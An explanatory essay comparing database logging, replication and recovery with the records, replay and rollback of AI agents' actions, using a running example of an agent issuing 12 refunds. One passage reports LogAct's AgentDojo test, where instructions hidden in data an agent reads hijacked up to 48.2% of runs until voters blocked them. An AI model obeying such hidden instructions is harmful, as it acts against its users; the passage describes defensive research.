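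The database estimates from past transactions how likely each value is to be used again. If the benefit of writing a data record exceeds a threshold and there is still room in the budget, it writes one. The budget becomes available gradually, following an assumed probability distribution for the time of the next failure, so the database can't use it up in the first few seconds.

Yao and colleagues tested the method on H-Store, the research system that VoltDB grew out of. In one test, eight machines each completed at least 30,000 TPC-C transactions before one failed. The table gives the number of transactions that recovery had to process. The last two columns show the results when the log held data records for some or all of the transactions that spanned several machines.

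| Transactions spanning machines | Commands only | Commands and footprints | Data records for 40% of spanning transactions | Data records for all spanning transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 240,031 | 30,015 | 30,201 | 30,076 |
| 10% | 240,597 | 39,285 | 36,054 | 30,674 |
| 25% | 240,197 | 57,026 | 50,465 | 35,617 |

The footprints alone made recovery about 5 times faster than plain command logging, which accounts for most of the reduction in recovery time. Yao and colleagues report that adding data records raised the speedup to about 10 times. Recovery was fastest when the log held data for every transaction that spanned machines and commands for the rest. That rule doesn't use estimates of benefit, so the 10-times speedup is little evidence of how well the estimates work.

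The adaptive method's throughput on TPC-C was close to that of command logging, at about 30,000 transactions per second, compared with 20,000 for row logging. But no transactions in that test spanned machines, so the adaptive method would not have written data for any of them. When up to 30% of transactions spanned machines, it still ran about 1.4 times as fast as row logging. In three-hour runs with deliberate failures, row logging completed the most work overall when a machine failed every five minutes. When failures were infrequent, logging commands with footprints did best.

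A single machine can also replay commands faster by using more of its processor cores. *Fast Failure Recovery for Main-Memory DBMSs on Multicores* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2016) describes PACMAN, a system that splits stored procedures into pieces and finds which pieces depend on each other. During recovery, it also uses the logged parameters to find pieces that can run in parallel. If a transfer from Amy to Bob is followed by a deposit for Bob and a transfer from Amy to Carrie, the last two can run at the same time after the first finishes, because they involve different accounts.

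Replaying the command log from five minutes of TPC-C took 70 minutes on a single thread, and PACMAN on 40 cores was 18 times faster. Replaying a row log with the same scheduling was faster still, because it didn't have to repeat any reads. Wu and colleagues also found that command logs aren't always smaller than row logs. On TPC-C, the database wrote 1.2 gigabytes of commands a minute, compared with 12.9 gigabytes of row changes. On Smallbank, a workload of small banking transactions, it wrote 1.3 gigabytes of commands a minute, compared with 1.2 gigabytes of row changes.

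### How two MySQL copies drift apart

VoltDB can insist on deterministic procedures because applications register them in advance. MySQL accepts almost any SQL command, and keeps what it calls a binary log so that other servers, known as replicas, can follow the changes on a source server. MySQL's *Replication Formats* describes three formats for this log:

| Format | What the source logs | What the replica does |
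|---|---|---|
| Statement | The SQL command | Runs the command |
| Row | The changes to each row | Applies the changes |
| Mixed | Commands by default, row changes for commands that may not replicate correctly | Either |

MySQL calls a command unsafe if its effects may not replicate correctly in the statement format. For example, a command that uses LIMIT without ORDER BY can delete one matching row without specifying which. MySQL's *Replication and the Query Optimizer* warns that the copies can then differ, because the software that plans how to run the command determines which row is deleted.

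Suppose account 17 holds 1,000 and has two pending payments, of 30 and 70. Someone deletes one pending payment with LIMIT 1, and a second command then subtracts all remaining pending payments from the balance.

| Command | Source | Replica |
|---|---|---|
| Before either command | 1,000, with 30 and 70 pending | 1,000, with 30 and 70 pending |
| Delete one pending payment | Deletes 30 | Deletes 70 |
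| Subtract the remaining payments | Balance 930 | Balance 970 |

Both servers have run the same commands in the same order without an error. The second command is deterministic, but it turns a difference in one table into a difference in another. With a row log, both servers would have deleted the same payment, and both balances would be 930.

MySQL's *Replication and LIMIT* explains that the statement format only produces a warning in this situation, while the mixed format automatically switches to rows. Random identifiers cause the same trouble. If a command inserts the result of UUID(), which generates a new identifier, each server generates its own. MySQL's *Replication and System Functions* suggests saving the identifier in a variable first, because the log then includes the variable's value. This is the same remedy as VoltDB's parameters, but it becomes impractical when a command inserts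 many rows that each need their own identifier. For the current time, MySQL automatically logs a timestamp with the command.

MySQL has to treat some commands as unsafe even when they may be safe. It classes every loadable function (code that users add to the server) as unsafe because it has no control over what the function does. In the statement format, it warns about LIMIT even when an ORDER BY has fixed which rows the command will affect.

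Row logging is now MySQL's default. Its developers have deprecated the setting that selects the format and expect row logging to become the only option. Row logging produces a larger log when one command changes many rows, but the developers evidently accept this to avoid copies of the database that differ.

### Deriving one level from another

The choice of log matters largely because one kind can't always be converted into another. Some conversions are possible, but each needs extra information and works in only one direction.

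PostgreSQL has a feature called logical decoding that translates its recovery log into inserted, updated and deleted rows. The log's record of an insertion identifies the table's file, the page and the slot, and includes the row's contents without column names or types. Logical decoding outputs each transaction's changes together when the transaction commits, and leaves out transactions that rolled back.

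To decode its log into row changes, PostgreSQL needs the schema (the description of the tables and their columns) as it was when each change happened, because someone may have added or removed a column since. It therefore keeps old versions of the schema in its catalogue for as long as a reader of the log may need them. An administrator must also turn on a more detailed level of logging in advance. Even then, by default an update to account 17 comes out as "the balance is now 900", without the old balance of 1,000. To get the old balance as well, the administrator has to set the table to log complete old rows.

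You can't tell from a row change alone which command caused it. A balance that fell from 1,000 to 900 could result from "subtract 100", "set the balance to 900" or "reduce the balance by 10%". These commands would have different effects on an account that held 2,000. MySQL has an option to add the text of the original command to a row log as a separate entry. The MySQL manual lists auditing a database as an advantage of statement logs.

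To work out the row changes from a logged command, one has to run it again. This requires the starting data, the version of any stored procedure used at the time, and a deterministic command. Yao and colleagues give the example of a command that sets B to twice A. Its log record contains the names A and B but no values from the database. To find B's new value, one must first find A's value, which may depend on every earlier command back to the last snapshot.

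Row changes can be derived from either a page-level log or a command log, given the right extra information, but neither log can be derived from row changes. Someone who logs only commands and later loses the snapshot can no longer tell what those commands changed.

### Graefe's remark about commercial systems

Graefe's remark that commercial production systems had not used logical logging for recovery was about databases that store B-trees on disk, where a crash can leave an operation half complete. Applied to all databases, the remark was already untrue in 2012, when VoltDB was using command logging.

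Wu and colleagues point out that an in-memory database avoids this problem because it never writes unfinished changes into the copy from which it recovers. In *Main Memory Database Recovery*, Magalhaes, Monteiro and Brayner (2021) found, much as Graefe had nine years earlier, that in-memory systems tend to use logical logging, while commercial disk-based systems such as MySQL and Oracle often log physiologically.

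MySQL appears on the physiological side even though its binary log contains commands or rows, because it repairs its pages after a crash from a separate log. The binary log is used to keep replicas up to date or bring an old backup forward, and both uses apply changes to a database that is already consistent. Logical decoding in PostgreSQL is similar, since recovery still uses the page-level log and the decoded rows go to other systems. Graefe's objection doesn't apply to any of these uses, but it would apply if someone replayed commands onto data that a crash had left half changed.

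## What are the corresponding levels in an agent's record?

A database both changes the data and writes the log, so its designer can choose whether to record a change to the balance of account 17 as bytes, a row or a command. When an agent changes something, the work is split among several programs, and each can record only its own part. The model generates the tool call, and the harness runs the tool. A database or file system that may belong to another company changes the data, and the operating systems of several machines move the bytes.

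### Who can record what

| Level | Who can produce the record | When it can exist | Nearest database level |
|---|---|---|---|
| File bytes and system calls | The operating system | During the action | Physical logging |
| State delta | The changed resource, or a program that compares it before and after | After the action | Logging of row values |
| Tool call and result | The harness | The call before the action, the result after it | Command logging |
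| Statement of purpose | The model, or the person who set the task | Before or after the action | None |

A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file, write bytes at a certain position or send data over a network. Programs can't do these things any other way, so a log at this level also includes files that a tool opened but left out of its result. Logging writes this way is close to physical logging, but the match is looser for a request to rename or delete a file, which is a small command.

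For a text file, the state delta is usually a list of removed and added lines. The common format also includes the file's name, a line number and a few unchanged lines on either side of the change, so a program can still find the right place if the text has moved up or down. This is much like physiological logging, which identifies the exact page but allows the position within it to change.

A delta normally exists only after the action runs, but it can exist before the action becomes final. A database can run a command inside a transaction, list the rows it changed and wait for approval before committing. Cordon's file changes are also provisional, so a reviewer can check them before they become final.

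The harness has the tool call before it runs, so it can follow the write-ahead rule by logging the call first, as LogAct does. Whether the record is closer to command logging or state logging depends on the call's arguments. "Subtract 100 from account 17" is a command. A call that writes a file and includes the whole new text is closer to state logging, so it is safe to repeat, but undoing it requires the old text.

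Databases have no level for recording the purpose of a change. An agent's task usually has at least two statements of purpose, the user's instruction and what the model wrote about its own action, and they can differ.

The same words in an agent's record can come from different sources. "12 refunds issued" might be a count from the database, text that a tool returned, or a sentence in the model's closing message. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the way a record came about its "provenance origin". They found that none of the earlier surveys they compared treated it as a separate dimension. If a record omits the origin of each entry, readers may trust the model's summary as much as the database's count.

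### Twelve refunds

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an agent to refund 40 dollars to each customer who was charged twice in March. The agent has a tool called refund_payments, which takes a month, a rule for choosing payments and an amount. The agent gives the rule as two payments of the same amount by the same customer.

The tool finds 12 customers. It adds 12 rows to the shop's refunds table, requests a 40-dollar refund for each customer from the card processor, and sends 12 emails. A fault had charged 11 of the customers twice for one order. The twelfth, customer 212, had bought two 40-dollar items and owed both payments. The shop has paid out 480 dollars, 40 of them wrongly.

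| Level | Entry |
|---|---|
| Bytes | The database server wrote 8,192 bytes at offset 40,960 of the file that holds the refunds table |
| State delta | Refunds table: 12 rows inserted, none updated or deleted. One of them reads: customer 212, 40 dollars |
| Tool call | refund_payments; month: March; rule: same customer, equal amounts; amount: 40. Result: 12 refunds issued |
| Statement of purpose | "Refund the customers whom the shop charged twice by mistake in March" |

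The byte entry shows that a page of the refunds table reached the disk. The page is 8,192 bytes long whether it holds one new row or 12, it may contain other people's changes, and the database may have written it minutes after the agent finished. An operating system log on the machine running the harness would show even less, probably only an encrypted connection to another server.

The state delta shows who received money and how much. It doesn't contain the rule that selected these customers, and the row for customer 212 looks like the other 11. The orders table lists two orders for customer 212 and one for each of the others, but nobody changed that table, so its contents can't appear in a delta.

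The tool call contains the rule, so a reader who knows that the shop sells many items at 40 dollars would see that equal amounts are a poor sign of a mistake. But the entry doesn't name any customers, because the tool returned only a count. The refund to customer 212 was also correct under the rule, since this customer made two equal payments in March.

The refund looks wrong only when compared with the statement of purpose, which contains the words "by mistake". The owner's instruction mentions only customers who were charged twice, and customer 212 literally was. But the statement gives no amounts or names, and it would read the same if the agent had refunded 11 customers, 12 or none. It may also not give the model's real reason. Wang and colleagues make the related point that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, as the two equal payments did with customer 212's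 refund.

### Where the likeness to databases fails

VoltDB can log commands because programmers register them in advance and write them without using files, clocks or the network. But many agents have a tool that runs any shell command. Instead of calling refund_payments, an agent could write a script and run it, and the tool call would contain little more than the file's name. The script could do anything, and the agent might edit or delete it afterward. The logged call is useful only if the record also includes the script's text as it was when it ran.

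Monitoring doesn't automatically record the steps inside the script either. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the same software as its coding agent Claude Code, a shell command gets a span, which is a timed record of one operation. The steps inside the command appear only if the command produces its own spans. Anthropic notes in its monitoring guide that Claude Code doesn't pass its export settings to the programs it starts, so even a script that produces spans needs separate settings to send them anywhere.

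One call can also change several systems. The refund tool changes the shop's database, the card processor's accounts and a mail service's queue, and no single transaction covers all three. If the card processor rejects one refund after the tool has added the rows, the refunds table shows 12 refunds but only 11 customers have their money. Even if each system keeps a good log, it numbers its own records, so LSNs can't put the three sets of changes in order.

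Other people write to the same data, too. If an employee refunds a thirteenth customer by hand while the agent is working, a program that compares the refunds table before and after the agent's run will find 13 new rows and attribute all of them to the agent. A database's own log can separate the employee's changes from the agent's, because each change belongs to a transaction, but only if the agent connects under its own account. It can also be unclear which user an agent acted for. Anthropic warns that when one service runs agents for many users, the SDK's telemetry identifies the service's credential, not the person the agent acted for. Developers have to add the user's identity themselves.

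Some actions leave no delta. The 12 emails change nothing in the shop's database unless the tool also writes a row for each, and an agent that reads every customer's address leaves the tables unchanged. Calls that the user refuses and changes that the agent reverses before the second snapshot also leave no delta. In these cases the tool call may be the only evidence.

Conversely, a delta can show changes that a reader wouldn't expect from the tool call. The database might have a trigger, which is a small program that runs whenever a certain table changes. If the trigger deducts loyalty points after each refund, the delta would also show 12 reduced point balances.

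### What the OpenTelemetry conventions record

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs report what they are doing. A program sends out spans, which form a tree called a trace, and each span has named fields called attributes. The project's conventions for generative AI define these names so different monitoring products can read the same data. In the example in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* (May 2026), the top span covers the agent's whole run. Under it are a "chat" span for each call to the model and an "execute_tool" span for each tool the agent used.

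The conventions are still changing. Every release from 1.37 to 1.41 changed them, including by renaming the field that identifies the model's provider, according to the database vendor Greptime (2026). Version 1.42 moved them from the project's main set to their own repository, which had no official release by 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). On 4 December, everything in the new repository still had the status "Development" and names could change (Holloran, 2026, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*).

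OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in a version from April 2026, gives these fields for a tool call:

| Field | Status | Value in the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation name | Required | execute_tool |
| Error type | Required if the call failed | (absent) |
| Tool name | Recommended | refund_payments |
| Call identifier, tool type, tool description | Recommended if available | An identifier; "function"; "Refunds payments that match a rule" |
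| Arguments | Opt-in | March; same customer, equal amounts; 40 |
| Result | Opt-in | 12 refunds issued |

Opt-in means that a program should leave the field out unless the user asks for it. The sample tool record for a weather lookup in OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* therefore contains the tool's name and type, the call identifier and the operation, but not the city. The default entry for the refunds would show when the agent ran refund_payments, that it took a few seconds and that it reported no error. It wouldn't show that the rule was about equal amounts or that 12 customers were involved. This is equivalent to a database command log without the parameters, which VoltDB could not use to replay transactions.

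The default is sensible because prompts and tool arguments often contain personal data and can be very large. OpenTelemetry cites storage costs, regulation and the need to give different people access to operational data and user data. Holloran adds that a tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than the database the content came from. For busy production systems, the April text recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access rules, and putting only a reference in the span. It still listed a common format for those references as future work.

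Users who turn on content capture get the arguments and the result, which make up the whole tool-call level. They don't get a state delta, because the tool-call fields don't include one. The result is only what the tool returned, so if refund_payments had a bug and returned "12 refunds issued" after adding 11 rows, the span would contain the wrong number.

A tool span also has no field for the purpose of the call. The tool description covers only what the tool does in general and is the same for every call. The closest substitute is the conversation on the "chat" spans, which is also opt-in and would include the user's instruction and any explanation by the model. In April 2026, the GitHub user Krishnachaitanyakc proposed a "plan" operation in *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation* (2026), arguing that planning has its own duration and error status. The proposal added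 no new attributes. By October, Wang's overview of the conventions listed planning among the agent operations, with a note that planning spans don't expose a model's private reasoning.

Products built for monitoring mostly follow the cautious default of leaving out content. Anthropic's Agent SDK sends no telemetry until a developer turns it on, and even then it omits what the agent reads and writes unless the developer asks for that too. By default, events from Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, contain only metadata, and the open-source agent OpenClaw exports no raw model or tool content.

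Telemetry meant for audit can vary widely in detail. When an organisation sets up its own collector for Claude in Excel, Word, PowerPoint and Outlook, Anthropic sends it the prompt text and the tool inputs and outputs. A company could therefore have the full tool inputs for an agent's work in a spreadsheet, but only the tool names for the same agent's work in a folder of files.

A trace also lacks the guarantee that write-ahead logging gives a database. The Agent SDK collects spans and log events in memory and sends them every five seconds by default, so refunds may go out before the record of them does. Killing the process loses any unsent data. If the receiving server is unreachable, the agent carries on and drops the data, and it reports no error unless a developer has turned on diagnostics. Many monitoring systems also keep only a sample of traces, and the conventions specify which fields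 a program should set early so that the sampling software can use them. These gaps matter much more in a record of changes than in measurements of a model's speed, because a missing span doesn't show that nothing happened.

Anyone who keeps traces for years will need to know which version of the OpenTelemetry conventions each one used, just as PostgreSQL needs the old schema to decode an old log record. Several versions are in use at once because OpenTelemetry told existing software that used version 1.36 or earlier to keep its old field names by default.

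### A record that pairs the call with its delta

Babu and Iyer needed records with both a call and its effects for a different reason. Agents with many tools often pick the wrong one, and a tool's published description covers how to call it better than what it changes. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, have a language model infer a "contract" for each tool, which lists what must be true before the call, what the call produces and how risky it is. Some of the evidence for the contract comes from traces of earlier calls, each with six parts:

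| Part of the trace | In the refund example |
|---|---|
| State before | No refunds for March |
| Tool | refund_payments |
| Arguments | March; same customer, equal amounts; 40 |
| Status | Succeeded |
| Output | 12 refunds issued |
| State after | 12 refunds for March |

The middle four are roughly what an OpenTelemetry span contains when content capture is on. A program can calculate the delta from the states on either side, without relying on the tool's output.

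Their experiments suggest that a tool's description is a poor guide to its effects. They scored the contracts with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong and missing items. When the models saw only a tool's name, the average score for effects was 0.86. When they also saw its description, input format and documentation, the score for preconditions rose from 0.77 to 1.00, but the score for effects fell to 0.77.

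In one failure, several models inferred from the documentation that a calendar search produces a list of events. The next tool updates an event and needs that event's identifier, which the traces showed was available after the search.

Babu and Iyer then used the contracts to decide which tool an agent should see at each of 283 steps. Contracts inferred from documentation by Claude Opus 4.8 selected the correct tool at 84.1% of the steps and no tool at 7.8%. Contracts inferred from traces selected the correct tool every time, partly because the traces came mainly from correct solutions to the benchmark's tasks and the test also followed correct solutions. In a further test on 102 tasks, agents succeeded 98% of the time when they saw one tool at a time, chosen with contracts based on both documentation and traces, and 77.5% of the time when they saw all 100 tools.

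The "state" in these traces is a set of variables from a fixed list, such as whether the agent has an event identifier yet, and is narrower than the contents of a database. A calendar search therefore has a delta, although it changes nothing in the calendar. For the refunds, such a list might contain a variable for "refunds issued", which would have the same value for 11 refunds as for 12. The emails would appear only if the list included a variable for them.

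Babu and Iyer acknowledge that choosing the list is itself a design problem, and that real traces may miss rare effects. They used 100 synthetic tools and mocked results, so nobody else was changing the data between the two states. In a real shop, the state after the call would include the employee's thirteenth refund, and nothing in the six parts would distinguish it from the agent's 12.

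## Can an agent's work be replayed or undone from its record?

A record of the state before a call, the call and the state after it is sometimes enough to repeat or reverse what an agent did. However, people who build agents use "replay" for four different procedures. One would pay the shop's refunds a second time, and another would rebuild the refunds table without moving any money. Undo works well for files and database rows that the harness controls, and much less well for actions taken through the card processor and the mail service.

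### Four procedures called replay

Suppose the agent issued its 12 refunds early in April, and somebody goes back to the record the next day.

| Procedure | What it needs | What runs again | Effect on the refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the recorded run | The log of events | Nothing | None |
| Rebuilding the agent's context | The model's outputs and the tool results | The code that assembles the conversation | None, until the agent makes a new call |
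| Rerunning the tool calls | The calls and their arguments | Every tool | Up to 480 dollars more leaves the shop, perhaps to other customers |
| Reapplying the deltas | The changed rows and an earlier copy of the table | No tool | The copy gains the same 12 rows |

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) uses "replay" to mean reading back the record of a run. Its runtime keeps an append-only timeline of events. For every tool call that ran, the timeline should contain a permission decision, a start, and an end that marks success or failure, in that order. A call that the user refused has a decision and a "cancelled" ending. Developers can use the timeline to debug a run or find out why a payment went out, and a test can check that a new version of the software still writes its events in the expected order. Reading back the refund run would show the call, its arguments and the answer "12 refunds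 issued", but it can't recover lost data or do any harm.

Rebuilding the context means reassembling the model's earlier conversation so that a new process can continue it. The harness reads the model's earlier outputs from the log instead of running the model again to produce them. For the refunds, the rebuilt conversation would contain the owner's instruction, the call and its result. No money moves unless the model then makes a new call.

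Rerunning the tool calls resembles VoltDB's command logging, but the refund tool meets none of the conditions that VoltDB sets for its procedures. The tool reads live data, so its list of customers can change if, for example, a thirteenth customer's second payment from 31 March clears overnight or a bank cancels one of the original payments. A rerun would refund the same customers again if the tool doesn't check for earlier refunds, or only the new customer if it does, and neither would reproduce the previous day's refunds.

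Rerunning recorded tool calls is useful when the tools can reach only a copy. In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded the tool calls from an agent's runs and replayed them on three versions of a system to compare their speed. A live model would have acted differently each time, which would have spoiled the comparison.

Reapplying the deltas corresponds to redo in a database. A program takes a copy of the refunds table from before the run, such as the previous night's backup, and inserts the 12 recorded rows. The copy then matches the table as the agent left it, including the mistaken row for customer 212. If each row has its own identifier, the program can safely run twice because it can skip rows that already exist. It must switch off any trigger that deducts loyalty points, since the delta already contains the 12 lower balances. This process restores the shop's own record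 of the refunds, which may differ from the card processor's.

### Rebuilding the conversation from a log

*L3M*, from Amazon, computes the conversation it sends to the model as a pure function of the agent's log, meaning that the same records always produce the same conversation. The log holds the system prompt, the messages, each tool call and result, changes to the agent's permissions and budget, and any rewinds. L3M rebuilds the conversation from these records and never edits it. Some records, such as the harness's bookkeeping of its model calls, do not appear in the conversation. A change to the budget becomes a short note sent with the next user message, and a summary replaces the older messages it covers.

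In L3M, only the sequencer writes the log. Models and tools run outside it and report back through a queue. On each pass, the sequencer adds the new reports to the log and works out the next step, which might be a model call, a tool call or the end of the turn. Following the write-ahead rule, it stores that decision before it starts the action. If the process dies at any point, the next process closes whatever was left open, as if someone had interrupted it, and then continues with ordinary passes. L3M has no separate recovery procedure.

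The same rule makes it easy to rewind or fork an agent. To rewind, L3M appends a record that cancels everything after a chosen turn. The cancelled turns stay in the log but are left out of the model's view. To fork, L3M starts a new agent from the first part of another agent's log.

Even this log isn't enough to reproduce a request to the model exactly, because L3M adds a few unlogged notes suited to the model it is calling. Reproducing the request would also require those notes and the version of the software that formatted it. An identical request might still get a different answer. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) lists changing models and prompts among the things that complicate replay and make old runs harder to interpret. The log preserves the conversation up to its last record, and whatever the model does after that is new.

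What L3M recovers this way is the conversation. An outside action that the crash interrupted still has an unknown outcome.

### Storing the results of unpredictable steps

Durable workflow systems, such as Temporal and Restate, apply a similar idea to ordinary programs. According to Balakrishnan and colleagues, these systems record the result of every operation that might turn out differently if repeated, and return those results during recovery.

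The refunds could run as a workflow. Its first step finds the customers, the next 12 steps each pay one customer, and the last steps send the emails. If the machine crashes after the seventh payment, the system recovers by running the program again from the top, but each finished step returns its stored result instead of running. The first step returns the original list of 12 customers without searching the payments, and the seven finished payments return their confirmations without paying anybody. The program then makes the eighth payment and runs the remaining steps normally.

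This solves the problem of the changing list the way VoltDB does when it logs an interest rate along with the command. It doesn't show what happened to the eighth payment if the program crashed after sending the request but before logging the answer. A common remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the program sends with the request so the processor can recognise a repeat and ignore it.

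This remedy can fail when an agent is restored from a checkpoint. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, describes how the restored agent writes a slightly different request the second time. The outside service treats it as a new request and may make the payment twice. The agent may also reuse a permission it had already used up. To prevent this, the harness has to store the original request and its outcome and return them during recovery, so that the model doesn't write the payment request again.

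### LogAct

LogAct, which Balakrishnan and colleagues at Meta published in April 2026, organises the whole agent around its log. Every entry has a type, and no command runs until both the command and the decision to allow it are in durable storage.

| Entry | Who adds it | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | A user or another agent | The owner's instruction |
| Inference output | The driver | What the model wrote |
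| Intention | The driver | refund_payments; March; same customer, equal amounts; 40 |
| Vote | The voters | Approve or reject |
| Commit or abort | The decider | Go ahead |
| Result | The executor | 12 refunds issued |
| Policy | An administrator | Which votes a command needs |

The driver calls the model and extracts the command from its output. Voters, which can be programs with fixed rules or other language models, check the command. The decider applies the voting policy, and the executor runs what the decider has committed. Each component can add only certain types of log entry. The executor runs code that a model wrote, so it has no permission to add a vote for its own command.

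Because every command waits for a decision, the log can also be used to block commands. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. Against an older model with no defence, 48.2% of the attacks succeeded. A voter with fixed rules cut this to 1.4%, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 81.4% to 49.5%. Adding a second voter, a language model that could overrule the first, raised completion to 78.4% and left the attack rate at 1.4%. A language model had written the fixed rules after looking at the tested model's earlier runs on the benchmark, so new attacks would probably succeed more than 1.4% of the time.

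After a crash, most of LogAct's components recover by reading the log. The driver rebuilds its conversation without calling the model, because the log contains the model's outputs. Two drivers working at once would issue duplicate commands, so a new driver first adds a log entry to mark that it has replaced the old one. The other components ignore any command the old driver logs after that entry.

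The executor can't recover this way because it acts on outside systems. A database would redo or reverse the interrupted command, but a command such as "refund 40 dollars" isn't safe to repeat. LogAct has at most one command in progress at a time, so only one can have an unknown outcome. A restarted executor doesn't run that command again. It adds a special result entry, which the driver passes to the model. The model then proposes commands to read the log, inspect the surroundings, and finish or reverse the work, and these go through the voters like any others. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this semantic recovery, but say they can't guarantee a clean state afterward.

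They chose this approach because, in their view, each of the standard recovery methods depends on something that agents don't provide:

| Method | How it recovers | What it depends on | What an agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-ahead logging | Redoes or undoes logged changes | Operations of known kinds, each with a redo and an undo | Runs arbitrary code |
| State machine replication | Another machine runs the same commands on its own copy of the data | A complete, separate copy and deterministic commands | Changes outside systems that others share |
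| Checkpoints | Loads the last saved state and continues | State that someone can save in full | Changes systems that nobody can freeze or copy |
| Durable workflows | Reruns the program with stored results | Steps, and ways to reverse them, laid out in advance | Chooses each step as it goes |

The objection to durable workflows seems too strong on one point. A system can store the model's choice of its next step like any other unpredictable result, as LogAct's own driver does. The other half of the objection is sound, because nobody can write the reverse of a step in advance without knowing what the step will be.

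### The recovery test

Balakrishnan and colleagues tried semantic recovery on a job that computes a checksum for each of 2,000 folders in a large codebase. The job usually took a minute or two. They repeated it until the eighth run passed a three-minute limit, then stopped that worker, which had finished 1,184 folders. They started a second agent, gave it the first worker's logged commands, and told it to redo the last command, without repeating work if possible, and to fix any obvious cause of the slowness.

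The second agent first ran a short program to count the lines in the output file, and found 1,184. It compared this with the list of folders and found that 816 were left. It saw from the old command that the worker had been listing and sorting every file in each folder tree over a network drive before processing any of them. It replaced that part and tried the new version on one folder. These steps took 31 seconds. It then took 0.36 seconds to finish the 816 folders, which would have taken nearly two minutes at the first worker's pace.

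The log was enough for the diagnosis, because it contained the command with the slow code. It didn't show how much work remained, because one command covered all the folders and a result entry appears only when a command ends. The agent had to check the output file, which is a piece of state, to find out where to resume.

This was about the easiest possible case. The worker had written a line for each finished folder to a file that anyone could read. Computing a checksum twice does no harm, and nothing had left the machine. It was also a single run.

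Suppose instead that the refund tool had stopped after paying seven customers. The log would hold the command but no result. The refunds table would already hold all 12 rows, because the tool adds them before it contacts the card processor. An agent that counted rows, as the second agent counted lines, would wrongly conclude that every customer had been paid. It would have to check with the card processor to find out which refunds went through, and with the mail service to find out which emails were sent. The mail service might not keep a list that an agent can search.

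### How rare undo is

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found that 27 offered any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after state had gone bad, or what resources it required. They call their figures scoping estimates, not a census. Many of their searches specifically targeted rollback, deletion and permissions, so neglect of those topics is unlikely to explain the low number.

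The 27 also mix three kinds of rollback: reverting a fact the agent has stored, compensating for a task that stopped halfway, and reversing an effect outside the system, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues think the count is conservative for stored facts and almost certainly too high for outside effects. Two systems from 2026, Planarian and Cordon, do publish measurements of rollback, but they approach it quite differently.

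### Restoring a snapshot

Planarian saves the agent's environment at chosen moments so that a user, the harness or the agent itself can restore it later. Guo and colleagues call each saved version a statepoint, which covers local files, running programs and remote databases. They point out that systems such as LogAct and Cordon don't restore running programs, so a server the agent had started would be lost.

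To take a statepoint, Planarian waits for any tool calls to finish and freezes the agent's container, an isolated set of files and processes. It saves the memory of the processes, a snapshot of the files, and the agent's position in the sequence of remote calls. Much of this can happen while the model generates its next step, so the agent seldom has to wait.

Planarian can't take a snapshot of a remote database that belongs to someone else, so it keeps its own undo log. A proxy between the agent and the database turns each SQL command into three statements within one transaction. The first saves the rows the command is about to change, the second is the original command, and the third records the keys of the affected rows. To roll back, Planarian undoes the commands from the latest back to the position noted in the log, restoring old rows and deleting added ones. Then it restores the local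 files and processes. The proxy refuses any request it can't make reversible. The prototype handles only SQL.

In database terms, this is undo from logged row values. As in the bank example, writing an old row back also erases any change someone else has made to it since. Guo and colleagues assume that other users of the service don't affect the data the agent can read or change, which would rarely be true of a busy shop. Undoing added rows is safer, because deleting the agent's 12 refunds by their keys would not affect a thirteenth refund added by an employee.

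*L3M* handles the same conflict by refusing to undo the edit. Before a file tool writes, it saves the file's old bytes in the storage of Git, the version-control system. In the formal model behind *L3M*, an undo fails unless the file still holds the bytes the agent wrote. This protects anyone else's later changes, but someone then has to resolve the conflict by hand.

On 50 database tasks, using Planarian to take a statepoint after every request and roll back added 3% to the total time. Guo and colleagues also tested rollback in games, where an agent that could return to an earlier statepoint scored 15 times as much in Mario as an agent without Planarian, and 1.4 times as much in Flappy Bird and in a simplified Minecraft. Some of this gain didn't come from rollback, since a version that only took snapshots also beat the agent without Planarian, perhaps because the snapshots changed the timing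 of the game.

These systems differ in what the agent remembers after an undo. Planarian leaves the conversation unchanged and adds a note about the restored state and earlier attempts, so the agent has a record of what already failed. L3M removes the cancelled turns from the model's view. Sun and colleagues' agent keeps failed steps out of its memory but passes the feedback on them to the next attempt. A model that keeps the full history may act as if a file still exists after the undo has removed it, while one that loses the history may repeat a mistake. None of the three papers compared these approaches.

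### Discarding changes that haven't taken effect

Cordon, by Chen and colleagues, mostly avoids the need for undo by delaying changes until the end of a task. It puts file changes into a shadow copy. The agent sees the shadow version of any file it has changed, while everyone else sees the original. If Cordon approves the task, it copies the changes into the real workspace. If not, it deletes the shadow copy. Messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox, each with an idempotency key and a note of whether Cordon has sent it.

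They tested rollback on five prepared sequences in which an agent makes a mistake, Cordon or Git reverses it, and a check tests whether the work can continue. No language model took part, so the sequences were the same each time. There were 15 trials of each method:

| Method | Median time to roll back | Median time including the failed step and the check | Median differences left in the files | Work could continue |
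|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 179 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git restore and Git reset left the agent's new files in place because Git had never tracked them. Adding Git clean removed those files, but the method still failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions, which Git doesn't fully record. Cordon rolled back fastest because it had done most of the work beforehand, but that preparation made the whole sequence slower than with Git.

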